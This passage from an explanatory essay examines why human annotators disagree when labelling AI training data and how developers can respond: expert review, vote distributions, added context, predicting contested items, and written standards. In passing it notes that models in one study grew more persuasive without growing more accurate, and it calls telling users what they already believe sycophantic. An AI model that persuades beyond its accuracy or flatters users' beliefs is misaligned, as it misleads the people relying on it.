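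More time should help people who ran out of it, as some judges in Wen and colleagues' study may have. It will do little for those who don't know the relevant mathematics. The people who merely answered again in the 2018 study didn't improve, but they were reading single sentences, so lack of time probably wasn't their problem. Developers can test whether time is the problem by giving a randomly chosen half of the annotators twice as long.

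An expert who is right 90% of the time is about as accurate as the majority vote of 40 independent annotators who are each right 60% of the time. On questions where ordinary annotators are right only 40% of the time, no number of their votes can match the expert. Sending only contested items to experts saves money but misses mistakes that nearly everyone makes. If each annotator has a 10% chance of being right, five of them will agree on the wrong answer 59% of the time. Developers should therefore also send experts a random sample of uncontested items.

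Evidence is often easier to provide than expertise. Participants in the 2018 study said that others had pointed out details they had overlooked or assumptions they had made without noticing. An annotator comparing the two proofs may need only a note that somebody disputes line 7. The note should give the best argument for each side, because a one-sided hint could persuade people of something false.

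AI assistance is most useful when it gives annotators something they can check, such as a counterexample, a failing test or a passage in a source. A fluent verdict is riskier, because the language models in Wen and colleagues' study became better at convincing people without becoming more accurate.

AI votes also tend to be wrong in the same way. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers had labelled each comment as sexist or not. In 71–86% of the cases where the model disagreed with the majority label, it called a comment sexist when most annotators hadn't, so 25 runs of such a model are far from 25 independent votes. Using different models gives more variety. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, changing the model altered the labels more than changing the persona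 it was told to adopt, and the project used disagreement between models to decide where experts should revise the labelling instructions.

### Remedies for subjectivity

More votes measure a difference in taste more precisely but don't remove it. For the necklace answers, suppose that 60% of users want the long one and 40% want the short one. The developer could do four things:

| Policy | Users who get the answer they prefer |
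|---|---|
| Give the long answer at random 60% of the time | 52% |
| Always give the long answer | 60% |
| Always give the short answer, as a rule | 40% |
| Guess each user's taste with 90% accuracy | 90% |

A system that varies its answers to match the distribution of votes does worse than one that always gives the majority answer, because it often gives people an answer that someone else wanted. The distribution is more useful as a record. Developers can use it to see how many people a policy will disappoint, and they can include it in training through distributional reward models.

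Training on vote shares can make a model's predictions worse on comments that annotators agree about. Bazaid and Zubiaga compared training on majority labels with training on "soft labels", where a comment that two of three annotators called sexist counts as two-thirds sexist. Accuracy on the majority label hardly changed. The soft-label models' predictions were closer to the annotators' vote shares on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, but further from them on unanimous comments in six of the eight.

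A model can become less confident without learning which comments divide people. Suppose it gives a 95% probability to "sexist" for two comments, one of which received two of three votes for that label and the other all three. Lowering both predictions to 85% reduces the error on the first from 28 points to 18 but raises the error on the second from 5 to 15.

Adapting to the user works best for matters such as length and format, where one person's choice affects nobody else. It helps only if the system guesses the user's preference more accurately than the majority policy would, which in this example means more than 60% of the time. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic traits are a weak basis for such guesses. A stated preference or the user's earlier choices should be better. Adapting is the wrong remedy for a false belief, because telling each user what they already think about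 antibiotics is sycophantic.

An explicit rule suits cases where people have to share one outcome. A forum, for example, can't remove a comment for some readers and leave it up for others. A company may also want a rule because it has to answer for what its system does. Adopting a rule doesn't mean the people who preferred something else were mistaken, so developers should keep their votes.

### Remedies for underspecification

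The obvious remedy is to add the missing fact to the question. In HealthBench, missing context more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, so the potential gain is large.

In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested a procedure that chooses between adding context and holding a discussion. Annotators mark a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single one. If one annotator marks 2 to 3 on a ten-point scale and another marks 7 to 8, each is fairly sure and they disagree. If both mark 2 to 8, each finds the item ambiguous. Ambiguous items get more context, such as the comment an online post was replying to. Items that annotators disagree on go to a discussion group, which writes a guideline for future annotators.

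The researchers tried this on judgments of how similar two words are and how toxic a comment is. Among the most ambiguous tenth of items, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. Among the most disputed tenth, guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. Giving context for every item slightly increased average disagreement, though not significantly, perhaps because people who now understood a comment found that they disagreed about it.

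These results are promising but weaker than they look. Each task had 50 items, so the most uncertain tenth was only five items, chosen because their first scores were extreme. New annotators would probably have given less extreme scores even if nothing had changed, and no control group re-rated the unaltered items. The direct comparisons between context and guidelines on those items weren't significant. A simulation that gave each uncertain item its matching remedy lowered both averages across the whole data set, but not significantly.

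The guidelines also had limits. One guideline was that condescending statements are likely to be toxic, but this only leaves people to disagree about what counts as condescending. For word pairs, the guidelines made the most disputed items more ambiguous, possibly because they made people think of meanings they had overlooked.

Someone may also mark a wide range because they lack information, because the judgment is hard, or because they would be content with any of those ratings, so the first of the five questions is still necessary.

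When the missing fact is about a real user, annotators can't supply it, so the system may have to ask. Suppose a wrong guess about the database request wastes five minutes and a clarifying question takes one. If the likelier reading is right 60% of the time, guessing wastes two minutes on average, so asking is better. If it is right 95% of the time, guessing wastes only 15 seconds on average, so guessing is better. When the answers for both readings are short, giving both can be better than guessing or asking. Developers who want the system to ask also have to reward it for asking, but the AI judge in *Diverging Preferences* tended not to reward clarifying questions.

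### Can the text show which items will be contested?

If a model could predict disagreement from an item's text, developers could reserve extra votes and discussions for the items that need them. So far, such predictions are better than chance but not reliable.

Simple features of a text carry little information about disagreement between people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested six features, including hedging language, and only length had a significant association with disagreement. People disagreed more about longer texts, possibly because these contain more details to miss or more points on which tastes differ.

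In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) trained models to predict how much ratings of offensive, hateful or toxic language would vary. Predicted and observed variance correlated at 0.29 to 0.45. A perfect model would not have reached 1, because most items had only four or five ratings, so the observed variance was a rough estimate.

They also proposed an index for opposed camps:

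opposition = 2 × min(share of low ratings, share of high ratings) × (1 − share of middle ratings)

If half of the annotators choose the lowest of three ratings and half choose the highest, the index is 1. If a third choose each rating, it is 0.44. The models' predictions were least accurate, and often too low, for items with a high index, which are the items a developer would most want to be warned about.

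Predicting disagreement directly may work better than predicting each annotator's answer and comparing the predictions. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues tested both approaches in *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), using arguments that people had labelled with the values behind them, such as achievement or security. The best direct model scored 0.80 on F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, while the indirect models scored 0.25 to 0.36 and random guessing scored 0.51. But the study used four annotators and called an item subjective if even one of them differed, so one person's mistake could make an item count as subjective. The best model also performed worst on the values that caused the most disagreement. In the tests by Bazaid and Zubiaga, models trained on vote shares scored higher on F1 than models that predicted each annotator's label in all eight comparisons, partly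 because they marked more comments as contested than the annotators did. Neither approach was consistently better at ranking contested comments above unanimous ones.

General-purpose language models don't predict annotator disagreement well either. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. On HelpSteer2's comparisons of chatbot answers, the best correlation between predicted and actual variance was 0.23. When people were deeply divided, models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers beat ordinary chat models at predicting the real vote shares in only 18% of matched comparisons. In most of the cases the researchers read, the reasoning models' output treated the guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way.

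Asking the ordinary models to think step by step did help. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) also reports a small but significant gain from telling a reasoning model to consider annotators' different perspectives.

Those models are now old, but the results for Arabic comments come from November 2026. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked contested comments above unanimous ones with an AUROC of 0.536 to 0.620, where 0.5 is chance. The best smaller model, trained on the annotators' labels, reached 0.672. If its scores follow bell curves, flagging the third of comments it scores highest would catch about half of the contested ones, compared with a third for random flagging.

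People aren't much better than the models at predicting disagreement. Annotators in the 2018 study predicted it with 61% accuracy on the sentences about people and places, and no better than chance on sarcasm. Prediction is good enough to help decide where to collect extra votes, but the models don't show why an item is contested, so they can't replace the five questions.

### Written standards and preserved variation

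Some people hold that developers should write a standard and train annotators to apply it. A product has to behave consistently, and users will reasonably complain if a system refuses a request on Monday and accepts it on Tuesday. People can also inspect and revise a written standard. Without one, the system's behaviour depends on the tastes of whoever was hired. On this view, annotators stand in for the developers, as in the first of Coyne's three models, and a departure from the standard is an error, as in the definition that Harvey and colleagues used.

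Xu and colleagues argue instead that variation in human values is worth preserving for its own sake, whether or not it improves a model's performance. They want developers to choose annotators the way survey researchers choose respondents, by defining the population and setting quotas, and to publish each annotator's labels, though they accept that this costs more.

Even a developer who cares only about the product has reason to be cautious about standards. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes a study of television violence whose researchers wrote detailed definitions to make annotators agree. The annotators agreed, but their labels put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as an action crime series. Few viewers would see violence that way. Kraus and Kroll recommend strict definitions for things that anyone can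 observe, such as the number of words in a document, and more reliance on people's own judgment when a task draws on their beliefs and experience.

A written definition doesn't guarantee that everyone will apply it the same way. Bazaid and Zubiaga gave GPT-5.6 Terra the same definition of sexism that their annotators had used. They examined 89 comments that the model labeled sexist but that most annotators and the smaller models labeled not sexist. Of these, 35 were religious or modesty advice, and all three annotators had labeled 23 of those 35 not sexist. The definition covered stereotypes and discrimination but didn't specify whether advice about dress counted as either.

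Finding out why annotators disagree can settle part of this dispute. Neither side wants to preserve labels that come from slips or misread instructions, and Xu and colleagues explicitly exclude them. If annotators contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, there is little lasting variation between them to preserve. If they keep disagreeing after training on a standard, repeat tests and interviews can show whether the standard is unclear or they understand it and reject it. The tests can also be used to estimate how many people a rule would overrule.

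They can't decide whose judgment should count. *Jury learning*, a method Xu and Jurgens describe, makes that choice visible. A model predicts how individual annotators would vote, and the developer chooses the make-up of a jury. Suppose 20% of one group and 80% of another find a comment offensive. A jury drawn 90% from the first group would cast 26% of its votes for "offensive", while one drawn 70% from the second would cast 62%. The verdict changes with the jury's make-up, even though nobody has made a mistake.

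Developers make this choice even when they don't use such a method. After a pilot in which some participants' labels differed markedly from the others', Bazaid and Zubiaga required annotators to be citizens of the country whose dialect they labelled, and to have been born there and still live there. This requirement suits a study of how a national community judges sexism, but it excludes emigrants and immigrants, who also read the comments. Each panel had two men and one woman, so whenever the woman disagreed with both men about whether a comment was sexist towards women, the majority label was the men's.

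The two positions are easier to combine than the argument suggests, because one is mostly about what a system does and the other mostly about what its developers record. Xu and colleagues point out that a court issues one binding ruling and still publishes the dissenting opinions. A company could likewise tell its system to answer briefly while still recording the votes of the 60% who wanted the long answer about necklaces. When the company next reviewed the rule, it would know whom the rule disappoints. But if the company could let users choose the length, it would need a better reason than consistency to impose one length on everybody.
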